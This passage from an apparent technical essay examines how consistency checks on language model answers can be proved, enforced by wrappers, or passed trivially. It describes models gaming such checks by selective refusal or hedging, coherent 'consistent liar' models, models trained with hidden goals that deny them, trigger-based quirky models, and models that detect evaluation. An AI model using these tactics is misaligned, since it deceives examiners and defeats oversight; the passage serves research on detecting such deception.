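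Lower bounds like these can refute the claim that a model never gives a certain answer. They can also prove inconsistency, since a model that answers yes with probability at least 0.7 to a statement and at least 0.5 to its negation breaks the rule whatever its unexplored answers are. They can't prove consistency, which also requires an upper bound. Wadhwa and colleagues built a faster version of this method, but with the same budget it proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did, and it couldn't prove any prompt safe.

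### From one pair to all pairs

Methods that cover many inputs at once have worked on networks with a few dozen units, while BEAVER handles models with billions of parameters but only one prompt at a time. Work on certifying language networks against word substitutions, which Nazeri and colleagues cite from 2019 onwards, falls between the two. It concerns changes to known inputs, so it is closer to the local proofs that Khedr and Shoukry found insufficient.

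The number of pairs is an obstacle even for a narrow template. Running 32 prompts at a time, Wadhwa and colleagues processed 300 prompts in under 25 minutes, or up to five seconds each. At five seconds each, the 10 million prompts about medicines and organs would take about 19 months on the same hardware. Short verdicts would need fewer runs and therefore less time. But the bounds for one prompt don't apply to another, so each new wording requires a new computation. An examiner can also compute sound bounds for a random sample of pairs, but the conclusion about the remaining pairs is then statistical.

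The other obstacle is that paraphrase and negation have no formal definition in natural language, which more computing power would not change. Boetius and Leue's method needs a generator that produces exactly the related inputs. This was easy for the medicine network because a switch marked the negation, but nobody can construct an exact generator for ordinary English.

The generator could be a second language model, since that is also a neural network. The proof would then cover every pair the generator can write, including pairs it wrongly presents as paraphrases, but no wordings it can't produce. A few wrong pairs only slightly change the failure rate measured in a sampled test, but even one can make a proof over all pairs impossible. If the generator ever pairs "M can damage the liver" with "M can help the liver", the property is false for any model that correctly gives them different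 verdicts.

The output test has the same weakness, because a program must decide whether an answer amounts to a yes. Wadhwa and colleagues allow any deterministic oracle to judge outputs, including another language model, and note that properties such as harmfulness have no complete formal specification. All their guarantees are therefore relative to the oracle. A consistency proof would depend on formal proxies for which questions are related and what each answer means.

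## Systems that are consistent by construction

Proofs about a language model itself cover either tiny networks or one prompt at a time. A designer can avoid analysing the model by wrapping it in a simple program that controls the model's input and what the user receives. If the program computes related answers from the same numbers, those answers are consistent with each other whatever the model outputs. Below, F is the probability the model assigns to a statement, and G is the probability the whole system reports for it.

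### Rewriting questions into a standard form

Suppose the program turns every question q into a standard wording c(q) before the model sees it, so that

$$G(q) = F(c(q))$$

Two questions with the same standard wording then get the same answer, provided the program stores and reuses each answer, since even greedy decoding can vary a little. The program can handle negation in a similar way. It strips every "It is not the case that" from the front of a statement and reports F for the rest if it removed an even number, or 1 − F if it removed an odd number. The reports for P and ¬P therefore always sum to 1.

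This guarantee covers every input, but only for relations the rewriter recognises. If the rewriter gives two paraphrases different standard wordings, the system may still answer them inconsistently. If it gives the same wording to statements with different meanings, the system answers both the same way even when only one is true. This happens, for example, when the rewriter turns "M may not damage the liver" into "M cannot damage the liver".

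Fixed templates make the rewriter exact but limit the sentences it can handle. A program might recognise twenty phrasings of "[medicine] can damage the [organ]" and have to refuse everything else, or pass it on without a guarantee. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a study of the inner workings of language models, involved a similar trade-off because it used pairs of paraphrased prompts that were identical except for one name. A language model drafted the templates, the researchers checked them, and a script filled in the names. They ruled out having a model paraphrase on the fly because even strong models swap in pronouns, drop modifiers or reorder the sentence.

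A language model can rewrite far more questions than templates can, but its output may also depend on the wording. A demanding version of this task is *autoformalization*, the translation of ordinary mathematical statements into a language that proof software can check. The prompt in *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing* (2025) specifies a formal statement with "the exact same logical meaning". *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) reports a case where a model correctly translated a claim worded as "if A then B" but failed on "A implies B". When both translations of a reworded pair passed the proof software's basic checks, they were nearly identical, with a median similarity of 1.000 out of 1 over 401 pairs. A program may therefore be able to detect many of the failures and turn them into refusals.

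Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, accepts that nobody can prove such a component correct. The paper's certificates are machine-checked proofs about the software around a model, and each lists its unproved assumptions by name. One of these, "ParaphraseOracle", is the judgement that two wordings mean the same. Koomullil also tested whether embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent a text's meaning, change more when the meaning changes than when only the wording does. This held for only 20–30% of short, deliberately difficult queries, but 98–100% of long paragraphs. Questions about medicines are short, so a system that standardises them by finding the stored question with the nearest embedding would need this to hold for short text.

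Apart from rewriting errors, the system is exactly as accurate on every wording as the model is on the standard one. Faghih and colleagues found that rewording usually has little effect on average accuracy, so the system's average accuracy should be close to the model's. But when the model gets the standard wording wrong, a user can no longer get the right answer by rephrasing.

Pooling answers to several paraphrases of a question doesn't guarantee the same answer for every wording. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) has a model paraphrase a question, answer each version and choose among the answers. A user who words the question differently may get different paraphrases and a different answer.

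### Averaging a statement with its negation

The program can instead ask the model about both P and ¬P and report

$$G(P) = \frac{F(P) + 1 - F(\neg P)}{2}$$

For ¬P the same rule needs the model's probability for ¬¬P. If the program rewrites ¬¬P as P, then

$$G(P) + G(\neg P) = \frac{F(P) + 1 - F(\neg P)}{2} + \frac{F(\neg P) + 1 - F(P)}{2} = 1$$

Without that rewriting, the last F(P) becomes F(¬¬P), and the sum is

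$$G(P) + G(\neg P) = 1 + \frac{F(P) - F(\neg\neg P)}{2}$$

If the model gives P and its double negation probabilities that differ by 0.1, the sum of the two reports differs from 1 by 0.05. The sum can also differ from 1 if the program draws fresh random answers for each report. Imel and Qi avoid this by recording one answer to each request and deriving both reports from that pair of answers.

For the model that gave 0.7 to M's liver damage and 0.5 to its negation, the system reports 0.6 and 0.4. The system favours P exactly when the model gives P a higher probability than ¬P. This removes a general tilt towards yes or no, because the same amount added to both probabilities cancels out. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* describes the tilt in its results as a bias of this general kind and cites evidence that such biases are often removable.

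Averaging works badly for a model that ignores negation. If the model gives 0.9 to both P and ¬P, the system reports 0.5 for each. If P is true, the squared error on ¬P falls from 0.81 to 0.25, but the error on P, which the model had answered well, rises from 0.01 to 0.25.

Imel and Qi show that averaging lowers the mean squared error over the two wordings by δ²/4, where δ is the complement discrepancy, though one of the two answers may get worse. In their opinion simulations, averaging reduced this error for all three models, but after the final round only one model had a lower error than it did with the better of its two original wordings. Llama's error was 0.071 on one wording and 0.345 on the other, so averaging made answers less accurate for a user who happened to choose the better wording. Averaging also takes two model calls per answer.

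*Logical Negation Augmenting and Debiasing for Prompt-based Methods* (2024) already used a model's answer about a negated statement to adjust its answer about whether the original statement followed from given facts.

### Letting a solver choose the answers

A solver can enforce many relations at once. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) stored a model's yes-or-no answers about animals and plants, along with 2,612 rules such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and gave each answer and rule a weight. A weighted MaxSAT solver then chose the final answers to minimize the total weight of the original answers it changed and the rules left broken.

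In an invented case about M, the model answers yes to liver damage with weight 0.9 and no to organ damage with weight 0.6, but a rule requires that liver damage imply organ damage. The solver changes the organ answer to yes because reversing it carries a penalty of 0.6, compared with 0.9 for reversing the liver answer.

People had to collect the rules for BeliefBank. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduces ConCoRD, which instead uses a second model to predict which answers imply or contradict each other. In one example, the first model's most likely answer was Tbilisi for the capitals of both Georgia and Afghanistan. The second model flagged the contradiction, and a solver changed the answer for Afghanistan to Kabul. The solver can only choose among answers the first model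 proposes, so it can't correct an answer when every candidate is wrong.

Both studies used versions of a question-answering model called Macaw. In the table, F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of true statements that the model answers "yes" to. Consistency is the share of applicable hand-collected rules that the answers obey. The starting scores differ between the studies, so only comparisons within a study are reliable.

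| System | Source of the rules | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeliefBank, Macaw-Large | Hand-collected | 69.3 → 85.8 | 72.5 → 96.0 |
| ConCoRD, Macaw-Large | Guessed by a model | 83.1 → 91.4 | 83.5 → 92.0 |
| Same solver, Macaw-Large | Hand-collected | 83.1 → 86.2 | 83.5 → 93.4 |
| ConCoRD, Macaw-3B | Guessed by a model | 85.5 → 93.1 | 87.1 → 94.7 |
| Same solver, Macaw-3B | Hand-collected | 85.5 → 90.5 | 87.1 → 93.6 |

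Accuracy rose a lot, partly because the model's errors were mostly false statements it had accepted. In the BeliefBank study, it accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it agreed that a poodle is a bathroom. Rules that make categories mutually exclusive can remove many such errors. The solver reversed "a pine is a vertebrate" because keeping it would have meant giving up "a pine is a plant" and "a pine is a tree".

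Rules can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, but it also said that rats have tails and catch mice. Several weak rules linking such traits to cats added up, and the solver changed the answer to say that a rat is a cat. In the ConCoRD study, guessed rules gave better F1 than hand-collected ones, which Mitchell and colleagues attribute to how their method detects and filters relations. But the best guessing model differed between tasks, and they could not predict which one would suit a new task.

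Neither system guarantees full coherence, because both penalize rule violations instead of forbidding them. If the rules were absolute and didn't conflict, the chosen answers would obey all of them, but a missing rule could still let a contradiction through.

Timing matters too. BeliefBank revises its stored answers as new questions arrive, so an early user may hold an answer that the system has since reversed. Those two answers contradict each other even if the stored set never does. A system can prevent this by treating every answer it has given as final:

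1. It asks the model for a verdict on the new statement.
2. It gives that verdict if some possible world fits it and all earlier answers.
3. Otherwise it gives the opposite verdict.

At least one of the two verdicts always fits, because the earlier answers all hold in some possible world and the new statement is either true or false there. The system's answers therefore never contradict each other, provided the program translates every statement into logic correctly, though each check can take exponential time. Early mistakes also become permanent. If the first user asks whether M harms no organ and the model wrongly says yes, the system must tell every later user that M does not damage the liver.

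### Repairing probabilities

For probabilities, the solver's counterpart is projection, which finds the nearest set of numbers that satisfies the rules. When the only rule is negation, this is the same as averaging. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tested projection on forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search. For each of 1,587 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as the negation, a full list of rival outcomes, or a series of increasingly broad events.

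Projecting a model's forecasts to make them consistent can make some of them less accurate. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which can't both be right. Projection changes both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, both forecasts improve. If they are 40% and 30%, projection changes the first forecast from exactly right to 5 points too high.

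The repair is exact only within each group of about seven questions. The answers to two of the original questions can still be inconsistent with each other, as with Paleka and colleagues' patched forecaster. The repair also assumes that the written relations are correct. A judge model rejected 35 of the 404 lists of rival outcomes. The researchers checked 50 approved groups of each kind by hand and found no errors, so the error rate for each kind is at most about 5.8% with 95% confidence.

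### Training a model to be consistent

Yuan and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to read the forecasts in a group along with GPT-5.1's reasoning and produce new forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy, penalised violations and discouraged large changes. The table shows how much this model and other methods changed the Brier score and violations relative to the original forecasts, so negative numbers are improvements.

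| Method | Brier score | Violations, negations and rival outcomes | Violations, ladders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1, told the rules and asked to reconcile | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |
| Average of ten runs per question | −6.6% | −41.5% | −53.5% |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86.1% | −82.5% |
| Trained without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −51.7% | −37.4% |
| Trained without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −81.7% | −79.4% |

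The penalty reduced violations, but the model trained without it was about as accurate. Most of the accuracy gain depended on the reasoning. The trained model's lead over a plain average of ten runs could be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Unlike projection, training doesn't guarantee consistency on the next question. The root-mean-square error in the sum of a negation pair's probabilities, which should be 1, fell from about 0.22 before training to 0.07 after it. Testing can bound the remaining violations only for questions like those in the test. A designer could remove these violations within each group by projecting the trained model's output.

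Other training methods have the same limit. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) pre-trains models to predict whether the next sentence will contain a negation. After the training by Yoon and colleagues, some answers still stayed the same when the question was negated. Andrews and Sarkar propose a training penalty equal to the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against a group of forecasts. This would measure each group's incoherence exactly, but the trained model could still be incoherent on other groups.

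### The averaging proof works for any F

The averaging proof assumes only that F returns a fixed number for each statement. Suppose F ignores meaning and computes its number from the letters, giving 0.93 for "M can damage the liver" and 0.12 for its negation. The system reports 0.905 and 0.095, and it will pass every negation check. It would also pass if all of the model's beliefs were reversed. Standard-form rewriting stays consistent when the stored numbers are random, and the system that treats its answers as final stays coherent even if its verdicts come from coin tosses.

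A test result is evidence of honesty only if honest and dishonest models would produce it at different rates. With averaging in place, both are certain to pass, so a pass is no evidence that a model is honest or that its assertions are true. A pass by a model without averaging can provide some information because the model could have failed. In Andrews and Sarkar's stock test, the more coherent models also tended to forecast better.

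An examiner who wants that information has to see the model's answers before the program combines them. A report of 0.6 could come from answers of 0.6 and 0.4, which are consistent, or from answers of 0.95 and 0.75, which add up to 1.7 instead of 1.

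## Passing by refusing, hedging or always answering the same

A model can pass consistency checks without a wrapper by giving answers that never break the rules, most simply by refusing every question. Engineers who verify hardware and software also encounter systems that meet a requirement without doing anything useful, and they have a test for this.

### Vacuous satisfaction

In model checking, a program searches all possible runs of a system for one that breaks a formal requirement. A textbook requirement is that every request eventually gets a grant:

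$$\mathbf{G}(\text{request} \rightarrow \Diamond\,\text{grant})$$

G means "always" and ◇ means "eventually". A system that never receives a request meets this requirement even if it cannot grant one. *LASA* (Ankireddy, Paria and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definition that a system satisfies a formula vacuously if it satisfies the formula and some part of it makes no difference to the result.

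To find out whether part of the formula affects the result, the engineer replaces it with "true", then with "false", and checks the system against both versions. If the result is the same, the part makes no difference. The formula requires nothing when "true" replaces "grant", and requires that no request ever arrives when "false" replaces it. The system without requests meets both versions, so its pass is vacuous. A system that receives requests and grants them meets the first version but fails the second.

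Schuppan (2015), in *Extracting Unsatisfiable Cores for LTL via Temporal Resolution*, quotes an estimate by Beer and colleagues that typically 20% of formulas are trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In their experience, trivial validity always points to a real problem in the design, its specification or its environment.

### The test applied to consistency rules

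The negation rule requires that if a model gives verdicts on both a statement and its negation, the verdicts are opposite. If "the verdicts are opposite" is replaced with "false", the rule forbids giving verdicts on both. A model that refuses everything also meets this stricter rule, so it passes the original vacuously. To check for this in practice, the examiner only has to count the pairs that got two verdicts.

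A model that always answers yes fails the negation rule but passes paraphrase invariance. The condition that the two statements mean the same is vacuous here, because the model still passes when "true" replaces it and the rule requires the same verdict on any two statements.

The test catches only extreme cases, because a model that gives opposite verdicts on one pair and refuses everything else no longer passes vacuously. Work on software suggests that many bad specifications get past this kind of test. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,081 programs that a verifier had proved to meet specifications written by language models. A check for specifications that allow no input or accept every output flagged 104 of them. Concrete test cases flagged 1,672, usually with a counterexample.

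### Trivial answerers

The table shows how four trivial answerers do on the ten forecasting checks. "Always yes" assigns a probability of 1 to every question, and "always no" assigns 0.

| Check | Always refuses | Always yes | Always no | Always 0.5 | Arithmetic for 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.5 = 0.5 |
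| Consequence | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| AndOr | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 |
| And | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| Or | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1 |
| ExpEvidence | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0.5 = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 |
| But | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail | 0.5 ≠ 0.5 + 0.5 |
| Cond | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 ≠ 0.5 |
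| CondCond | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 ≠ 0.5 |

The forecaster that always answers 0.5 fails three checks by a wide margin. Its arbitrage scores are 0.17 on But, 0.07 on Cond and 0.19 on CondCond, and any score above 0.01 counts as a failure. Yet it has a lower average score and a lower failure rate than o1-mini, a reasoning model, even though it ignores the questions. Its average over all ten checks is 0.042, while Paleka and colleagues measured about 0.06 for o1-mini. It fails 30% of the checks, compared with about 46% for o1-mini on questions from forecasting sites.

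A forecaster that always gives the same probability c fails at least one of Negation and But, two of the ten checks. Passing Negation requires 2c = 1, so c = 0.5, while passing But requires c = 2c, so c = 0.

A forecaster can pass these ten checks with logic alone, although Paleka and colleagues expect that passing a variety of checks would be hard without a consistent model of the world. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to every basic question and every conditional one, 0.25 to "P and Q" and to "Q but not P", 0.75 to "P or Q", and 0.125 to three events all happening. These are the probabilities for independent tosses of a fair coin, so they are coherent and pass every check. The forecaster has to recognise how a question is built, but it needs no facts about the events.

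### The selective refuser

A model that would contradict itself on 200 of 1,000 pairs of statements can pass the consistency check by refusing one statement in each of those 200 pairs. It still gives verdicts on 1,800 of the 2,000 statements, and its pass isn't vacuous, because the model gives opposite verdicts on the other 800 pairs.

Asking about a statement and its negation in separate conversations doesn't stop a model from hiding a contradiction by refusing one of them. A capable model can work out what it would answer to the negation before it answers the statement, and a program around the model can ask it both. A model can also hide a contradiction by accident. If it was trained not to give patients false reassurance, it might answer "M can damage the liver" but refuse "M cannot damage the liver".

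### The hedger

A model that answers "It depends on the dose" to both a statement and its negation gives no clear verdict on either, so the examiner has to decide how to treat such replies. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a model to sort replies and counts a reply as hedging if it includes opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty or caveats. That definition also covers "Yes, except at low doses", which gives a verdict.

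*AbstentionBench* (2025) labels replies as full, partial or no abstention. Its researchers labelled 300 replies independently and settled every disagreement by discussion. An examiner who recognises only verdicts and refusals must count partial abstentions as one or the other, and the choice affects both the refusal rate and the contradiction rate.

Some hedges imply a verdict. The reply "it depends on the dose" amounts to a yes to "M can damage the liver", because it means that some dose does. In other cases the examiner can add the condition to the question, for example by asking about the recommended dose.

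### Five repairs and their costs

**Counting refusals as failures** makes the model that refuses everything fail every check and the selective refuser fail 200 pairs. It also restores the limit of three answers for proving incoherence, which refusals remove. But it treats an honest "I don't know" as a contradiction, and a model can escape the penalty by guessing consistently. Scoring can greatly affect how much a model guesses. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model trained on logic puzzles answered wrongly 62.5% of the time when training did not penalize wrong answers, and 4.7% of the time when the penalty was 1.

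**Setting a minimum answer rate.** Requiring a model to answer, say, 95% of the statements rules out refusing everything. But the selective refuser answered 90% of the statements and still left 20% of the pairs incomplete. A model that answers a share r of the statements can leave up to 2(1 − r) of the pairs incomplete, or n(1 − r) of the groups when a check uses n questions. At 95%, that is up to 10% of the pairs and 20% of the four-question CondCond groups. The minimum should therefore apply to the share of groups answered completely.

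The examiner can also count every incomplete pair as a possible contradiction. If 3,000 random pairs include 60 incomplete pairs and no contradictions, this raises the upper end of the 95% interval for the contradiction rate from 0.12% to about 2.6%. Any minimum answer rate is somewhat arbitrary, and a model can reach it by answering the easy questions. If many questions have no known answer, the minimum forces the model to guess.

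An examiner could score informativeness by how far probabilities are from 0.5, which would give a forecaster that always answers 0.5 a score of zero. Without an answer key, however, this rewards overconfidence. A forecaster could toss a coin to assign each statement 0.9 or 0.1 and give its negation the remaining probability. It would pass the negation check and look informative, but its expected Brier score would be 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from always answering 0.5. Scoring forecasts against outcomes would reveal the problem, but that requires the answer key that consistency checks are meant to avoid.

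**Asking again.** *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) tests models trained to forget hazardous knowledge. A program repeats each question that a model refused, in the same conversation, and records whether the model refuses again. The program recognises refusals by phrases such as "I don't know", but it also counts a bare "No." as a refusal, which would remove real answers from a yes-or-no test.

If a model refuses a question, the examiner should ask again in a new conversation so that the first refusal doesn't influence the second reply. If the model refuses 90% of the time, ten independent attempts produce at least one verdict 65% of the time. Repeating the question takes more calls, and a verdict that appears once in ten attempts may be a guess.

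**Comparing refusals within pairs.** A model that can't tell whether M damages the liver can't tell whether M leaves it unharmed either. It should refuse both questions or neither:

$$\forall t,t' \in T:\; q(t') = \neg q(t) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(v(t) = \text{refusal} \Leftrightarrow v(t') = \text{refusal}\big)$$

This is a 2-safety property, and the selective refuser violates it on 200 pairs. The same rule works for paraphrases. Other relations need more care, because a model may know that M damages some organ without knowing which one. It can then answer yes about organs and refuse the question about the liver. But a model that answers yes about the liver should not refuse the question about organs, because the first answer implies the second.

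Rules like these can also restore the limit of three answers without banning refusals. Suppose a model must answer yes to "φ and ψ" whenever it answers yes to each, must answer no to a statement exactly when it answers yes to its negation, and must never answer yes to a statement false in every possible world. At most three answers are enough to show any breach. A model that obeys all three rules is coherent, because if its verdicts couldn't all be true together, the rules would force it to answer yes to a statement false in every world.

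The drawback is that the rule for "and" suits only statements that the model treats as certain. In the earlier example of the 100 medicines, a model can correctly assign a probability near 1 to each medicine being safe but a low probability to all of them being safe.

### Why answering enough is a different kind of requirement

A model can never break a consistency rule that ignores refusals by giving fewer verdicts, but it can break a requirement to answer enough questions that way. The examiner therefore has to state that requirement separately.

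HyperLTL needs a similar precaution. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (2016) calls a formula satisfiable only if a non-empty set of traces satisfies it. Otherwise every formula whose only quantifiers are "for all" would be satisfiable, because the empty set, a system with no runs, satisfies it. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) studies hyperproperties combined with requirements on what the system does.

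The two requirements also need different evidence. One contradiction refutes a consistency rule, but a refusal doesn't refute the claim that a model answers at least 95% of all questions, because later answers can always raise the rate again. If the set of questions is open-ended, the examiner has to estimate the answer rate from a sample. For example, if a model answers 2,940 of 3,000 random questions, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 97.4% to 98.5%. If the list is fixed, the examiner can count the answers.

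Because of this difference, a developer can easily lower a model's contradiction rate by making it refuse more often, so the rate means little unless it is reported with the answer rate.

### How often models refuse or hedge

Few replies lack a clear verdict when the prompt requires a yes or a no. The share was about 3% in the 29-model test of words like "probably" and about 7% in Temkit's test. Prompts that leave the form of the answer open probably produce more such replies.

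Refusals can also be hard to recognise. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) analysed how 16 models word their refusals. For the Qwen models, 22% to 34% of refusals were implicit, compared with 20% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and at most about 10% for most of the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead with an alternative task in 67% of its refusals, which a careless reader could mistake for an answer. These figures don't measure how often the models refuse.

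None of the 16 models hedged in the refusals that the researchers coded. Refusing and hedging therefore seem to be separate behaviors, so a program that detects one may miss the other.

### Hedging as a mark of deception

Agents with a reason to deceive often hedge, and hedging is also a good way to pass a consistency check. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which a few impostors try to avoid detection by the other players, with copies of Llama 3.2 in every role. The models deceived mostly through vague or hedged statements and rarely stated outright falsehoods. Deception increased under social pressure but had no reliable link to winning. Llama 3.2 is an old model, so stronger ones may behave differently.

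In *RogueAI*, Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a person questions two agents about an invented incident, knowing that one of them has permission to lie. In 415 completed games in Italian, the deceptive agent gave shorter, less helpful and more hedged answers. A simple rule based on these signs identified it in 75.6% of games. Human players identified it in 56.6%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

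The rule could use the honest agent in each game as a comparison, which an examiner usually lacks. Without one, a single model's hedging could equally come from real doubt. A fairer test would compare the model's answers on a suspicious topic with its answers on other equally uncertain topics.

*DECOR* (Cai, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) measures evasion more directly. The method splits the information a model received into single facts, then scores how far its reply omits, distorts, sidesteps or obscures each one. This can reveal deception in a reply that contains no false sentence, which no comparison of verdicts could detect. But the examiner has to know what information the model had, and for M's side effects that is usually unclear.

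### When "I don't know" is the honest answer

A valid objection to all these repairs is that a model without enough information to judge whether M damages the liver should refuse both the statement and its negation. A score that penalizes refusing in this case would train the model to guess. But a consistency check can't distinguish this refusal from one by a model that could have answered, since both leave no verdicts to compare.

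*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives models two versions of each multiple-choice question about Arctic science. One includes the correct answer. The other replaces it with a wrong one, so the only correct response is to abstain. A model that always abstains fails the first version, and one that always picks an answer fails the second. The test shows whether a model abstains appropriately, but it only works for questions whose answers the examiner already knows.

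When a model refuses, the examiner can also ask what information is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to explain its refusals, for instance by saying that a medical case lacks the details needed for a diagnosis. A second model grades them, and it agreed with human raters on 86 of 100 explanations. If a model refuses the question about M on the grounds that no trial has measured liver function, the examiner can check that claim.

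A general remark about difficulty is weaker evidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* examined 44 refusals and found that models trained with low penalties mostly suggested they could solve the problem with more time, while those trained with a high penalty more often called it difficult. The models gave similar reasons whether the refusal had avoided an error or had come on a problem that models trained with lower penalties often solved.

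## The consistent liar

A model can answer every question without hedging or contradicting itself and still be lying, as the sales chatbot is when it denies that M causes liver damage.

### Why answers alone can't separate a liar from an honest model

The argument has two premises.

1. By definition, whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty depends only on its set of traces.
2. Two models with different beliefs can have the same set of traces.

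Two such models satisfy the same consistency requirements. So if one believes its answers and the other doesn't, no consistency requirement can distinguish the honest model from the liar.

The second premise is easy to picture, though critics can dispute it. Suppose two models both deny that M can damage the liver. One trusts the manufacturer's early reports and believes the denial. The other believes later trial data that show damage, but it answers every prompt as the first model would. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) studied a real case of this kind, using models trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. Two models denied having the same goal, but the denial was true of only one, and nobody could tell which from the replies.

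The argument applies to more than consistency checks. An answer key would show that both models are wrong about M, but not which one is lying. A proof covering every possible prompt would hold for the liar too. But the argument applies only to a liar whose answers exactly match those of some honest model, and only to tests of those answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues also trained classifiers on the models' internal numbers. For five of the eight models with hidden goals, the classifier scored a false denial as more suspicious than a true one at least 90% of the time.

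### Counting the coherent answer sheets

A small example shows how much a consistency check can rule out. M may or may not be able to damage the liver, the kidneys and the heart. These three facts are independent, so they allow eight possible worlds. Statements that are true in the same worlds are equivalent, so there is one distinct statement for each set of worlds, or 2⁸ = 256 in total. An answer sheet gives a yes or a no to each one.

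| Requirement | Answer sheets that meet it |
|---|---|
| None | 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ |
| Negation consistency | 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸ |
| Coherence | 8 |
| Truth | 1 |

The 256 statements form 128 pairs of a statement and its negation, and the negation rule allows one free choice per pair. Coherence allows one sheet for each possible world.

Passing the consistency check by luck is almost impossible, so a pass is strong evidence that the answers all come from a single picture of the world, though not of which picture. Seven of the eight coherent answer sheets are false, and a lying model can give any of them.

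Asking about more facts makes this worse. With n independent facts there are 2ⁿ coherent sheets, or 1,048,576 for 20 facts, but only one true sheet. If the model gives probabilities, every distribution over the possible worlds is coherent, so there are infinitely many coherent sheets.

### Three liars

The crudest liar works out what it believes and gives the opposite answer. It passes the negation check, because reversing two opposite answers leaves them opposite, and it passes the paraphrase check for a similar reason. The conjunction check can catch it. Suppose the model believes that M can damage the liver (P) but not the kidneys (Q):

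| Statement | Belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| P | True | No |
| Q | False | Yes |
| P and Q | False | Yes |

The model says that M can damage both organs but denies that it can damage the liver, which is a contradiction. If it believed that M could damage both organs, or neither, its three answers would be consistent and it would pass. The examiner therefore needs a pair of statements of which the model believes exactly one. A simpler test is to ask whether M both can and cannot damage the liver, because a model that reverses all its answers will say yes.

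Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues produced a partial version of this liar in 2023. They trained models to answer questions about short passages, using a judge that rated answers about fruit the wrong way round. When a passage stated that apples have low potassium, the trained GPT-3.5 answered that apples are known for high potassium. When the passage stated that apples have high potassium and the question was whether they have low potassium, it replied, "No, apples are not a good source of potassium." Only the "No" is correct, so an examiner who read just the first word would have recorded an honest answer. The model also repeated a false claim when asked again. After claiming that apples are square, it confirmed that they "are definitely square".

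A more careful liar picks a false world and answers every question as if that world were real. The sales chatbot, for instance, can answer as if M harmed no organ. It passes every check that an honest model with those beliefs would pass. Asking more questions doesn't expose the lie, because each new answer fits the same false world.

The last of the three is honest in most contexts and lies in a few. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Asking the same question with and without the name would expose such a model, but the examiner would have to think of trying "Bob".

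*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) gives a theorem about how many samples this takes. Let ε be the average, over the test prompts, of the largest gap between the probabilities that two systems give to any set of answers. If ε is 0, no test of the answers does better than guessing, however many samples it uses. If ε is above 0, a number of samples proportional to 1/ε² is enough. Suppose that one test prompt in a thousand contains "Bob" and the liar always answers those differently. Then ε is 0.001, and 1/ε² is a million. But if a single "Bob" prompt is enough to identify the liar, the rule of three gives about 3,000 prompts.

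A lying model that can recognise a test doesn't need a rare trigger to avoid detection. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that more sampling cannot determine what a model is like as long as the model can tell it is being evaluated.

The examiner also has to choose the right answers to compare. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards renting computing power from an invented company, Bird Labs, and to deny this. They trained it to behave like the original model with free users. It denied the goal to both groups, so an examiner would find the inconsistency by comparing its advice on where to rent, not its denials.

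### Questions with known answers

An obvious remedy is to include some questions whose answers the examiner knows. An examiner who knows whether M damages the heart can rule out half of the eight coherent sheets. A second independent fact leaves two sheets, and a third leaves only the true one.

This works well when the examiner already knows nearly everything. With 20 facts, ten known answers leave 1,024 coherent sheets, all of which match what the examiner can check. A known answer halves the number of remaining sheets only if the question splits the remaining worlds evenly. M damages at least one of the three organs in seven of the eight worlds, so learning that it does removes just one sheet.

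If a lying model can't predict which answers the examiner has, every lie risks being caught. Suppose it lies about 100 of 1,000 facts, and the examiner secretly knows a random 20 of the 1,000. The chance that none of the lies is among those 20 is about 12%. If the model lies about only one fact, the chance is 98%. Known-answer questions therefore discourage lying on a large scale but do little against one important lie. They also can't prove a lie, since a wrong answer may be an honest error.

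### The human simulator

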